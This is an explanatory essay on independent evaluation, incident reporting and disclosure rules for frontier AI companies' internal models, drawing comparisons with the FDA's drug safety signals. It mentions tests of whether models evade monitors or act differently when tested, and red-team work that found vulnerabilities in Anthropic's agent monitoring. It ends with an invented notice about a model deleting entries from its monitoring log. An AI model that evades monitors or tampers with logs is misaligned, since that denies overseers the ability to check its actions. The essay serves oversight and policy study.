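According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

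Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and in October METR was the only organisation at the top level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was at the lowest level and needed Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to defend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they examine. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's business, but the team that wins that business may not want a colleague to publish an embarrassing report. A group of evaluators has opposed such commercial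 ties in an open letter.

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they give the company time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, but some findings have no quick fix, and the public may need to hear about those sooner.

OpenAI's four pilots are short and fairly narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the staff's Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees.

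Even Apollo, which can interview staff, faces restrictions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks the company is ignoring a problem therefore cannot raise it with Apollo privately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

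The public will learn different amounts from each pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what its team will investigate, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls and whether models have done so during internal use. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But thezvi writes that Transluce will not be able to publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders cannot test themselves. He also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A longer Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, should cover how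 test results affect release decisions.

Outside investigators may have too little time, too. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but it was quoting the researchers' own description of their limits.

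Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. Even if an evaluator verifies a claim thoroughly and publishes it, the company can still go ahead with its plans.

An employee who cannot reach an evaluator may still be able to ask an outside expert a general question. For example, they could ask how often a test should show the same behaviour before anyone takes the result seriously, which need not reveal anything about a particular model. But the answer would be advice, not verification, and a pointed question from someone known to work at OpenAI could reveal a lot.

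### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

All the arrangements so far leave the company some freedom to delay. A legal deadline takes part of that freedom away. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. Both sets of limits appear in the notes to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

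A company with 15 days to report will often have to do so before it understands what happened. OpenAI took more than twice that long to explain the Hugging Face break-in. A company can still report early that the cause is unknown, which gives officials a chance to warn other companies or ask for evidence before someone deletes it.

These deadlines are for telling the authorities, so the public may hear much later. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. Charnock and colleagues describe these summaries as confidential, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish their general framework for managing such risks.

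Deadlines do not help when nobody notices an incident, which may be what happened in the Medicare case. Somebody also has to decide that an event is serious or critical enough to report. A break-in at another company is an obvious candidate. A test suggesting that a model might be evading its monitors is much less clear, and informed people will dispute such a result.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute the number. If the case goes ahead, it would be useful to learn how many of the 80 incidents the company reported to the authorities, and how quickly.

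### What a regular report could contain

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal models regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The reports would cover models whose work affects a company's research, development or computer systems, such as those that write training code, generate training data or test other models. Reporting would continue after a model's public release if the company still used it for such work.

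They sort the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A full report would say, for example, how much of a company's internal computing goes to these models, how long they work without human direction, whether anyone has tried to trick the monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

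- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Answers to these questions would have let readers of the Axios report compare the anonymous sources' claim about powerful unreleased models with a dated statement from the company.

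The paper acknowledges that disclosure has risks. Competitors could learn about a new training run, or speed up their own work after seeing that a rival had moved more computing to internal research. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around it. Companies might also avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose, or defend weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

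Charnock and colleagues think companies can address most concerns about disclosure by publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or independent testers. Some information could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. This seems right for trade secrets and security, but it works less well when the concern is embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep critical findings confidential so that companies are less afraid of scrutiny, but then the public would miss the findings it most needs.

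A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. Under one proposal the paper cites, a change would be significant if it undermined the company's last published argument that the model was safe. This test is sensible because a small increase in an ability could matter a great deal if the argument depended on the model lacking it. The test would still depend on the company noticing the change and admitting it.

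Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement would stay on the record. That is too optimistic, because a written record deters lying only if the truth is likely to come out, and OpenAI reportedly left warnings from its own staff out of its August reply to Congress.

Reports would be more useful alongside outside tests. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A report that only listed Anthropic's monitors would not have revealed those vulnerabilities. METR has also assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable ones.

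### How drug regulators publish early warnings

Medicine has much more experience of warning people before anyone has established a cause. *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, points out that trials of new drugs are often too brief to reveal every harm and may exclude vulnerable people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore collects reports of problems in people taking drugs already on the market. A report does not show that the drug caused the problem, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway.

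When adverse event reports suggest a possible risk from a drug, the FDA calls it a *potential safety signal*. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish these signals every quarter. It then investigates, and may change the drug's label, restrict its use or, rarely, take it off the market. Since March 2026, anyone has been able to search the underlying reports on a public dashboard in near real time, according to Lakhan's *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026).

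Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed 603 signals that the FDA reported between 2008 and 2019. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports that the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, leaving about 190 open. Of the resolved signals, 78.0% (about 320) led to regulatory action, nearly always including a change to the drug's label, and 22.0% (about 90) led to none.

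The 78% figure shows how often the FDA acted, possibly on weak evidence, so it doesn't establish that 78% of the warnings were true. The researchers looked more closely at 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found at least one relevant study for about 75% of them, but most of these studies described only one patient or a small series of patients, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Published research supported 30% of the regulatory actions, and assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in large databases, supported none.

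The other actions may still have been justified. The FDA may have had good unpublished evidence. Adding a warning to a label is also a mild step that leaves the drug available, so weaker evidence may be enough, as with Rudner's belt buckles. But a needless warning can also do harm, for instance by putting patients off a drug that would have helped them.

The FDA took three years or more to resolve most of the signals it published early, and the law sets no strict deadline, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. An AI company might replace a model several times in that period, so any similar system for AI would need a deadline for resolving a warning as well as for publishing it.

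A deadline would not remove two other differences between AI and medicine. The FDA is a public agency that holds reports about many companies' products, whereas an AI company usually holds most of the evidence about its own model and decides what to disclose. Drug signals also concern products that many people already take, so independent doctors can look for the same problem in their own patients. The comparison therefore works better for a released model, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, than for one that only employees can use.

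A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but developers may change an AI model every week, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Publishing how a company caught a model misbehaving could also help a later model avoid detection, a risk that doesn't arise with drugs. A patient who reads about a possible safety problem with a drug can ask a doctor for another medicine, but nobody outside an AI company can opt out of the risks from its internal models.

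Companies could still follow the FDA's basic practice of publishing possible problems, labeled as such, and later reporting what it decided about each one.

### A notice for an invented finding

Betz's advice to state uncertainty is a good start for such a notice, but readers also need to know what nobody has tested and which decision depends on the answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require a statement of the model version tested, the test environment, the other components running, and what might make the result misleading. These details take only a few sentences and make it harder for a company or a newspaper to exaggerate the claim.

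Suppose an AI company discovers that an unreleased model sometimes deletes entries from a log of its own actions, and doesn't know why. The company plans to decide in January whether to supervise the model less closely, so publishing a notice in December would give outsiders some time to respond. If the company refused to publish, an employee could send the same information to a regulator with the test records attached.

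> **Possible interference with monitoring by an unreleased model (first notice, 7 December).** Example AI gave one of its unreleased models 400 programming tasks between 1 and 3 December. In seven of them, the model deleted entries from a log that a monitoring program uses to check its actions. Two employees read the full records and agreed that the deletions took place. So far, only one version of the model has been tested, in a copy of the company's systems with no internet access and only one of the company's three monitors running. The instructions told the model to remove unnecessary files, so it may have been tidying up. Staff have not repeated the tasks without that instruction or searched records of the model's everyday use inside the company. The company is almost certain that the deletions happened, and staff would expect them in roughly 1% to 4% of tasks if they repeated the same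 test many times. The company thinks there is about a 30% chance that the model was trying to avoid monitoring, but this is a judgement by the staff involved, and some of them disagree. Example Lab, an independent tester, has had access to the model, the tasks and the complete records since 5 December, and may publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Other researchers cannot run the model, and the company is withholding details of the log's design because they could help someone evade the monitor. On 15 January the company will decide whether the model may change its training code without a person approving each change. Until then, a person will approve every change. The company has not set a date for public release. It will publish an update by 21 December, even if it has no new results, and will correct this notice if Example Lab finds a mistake.
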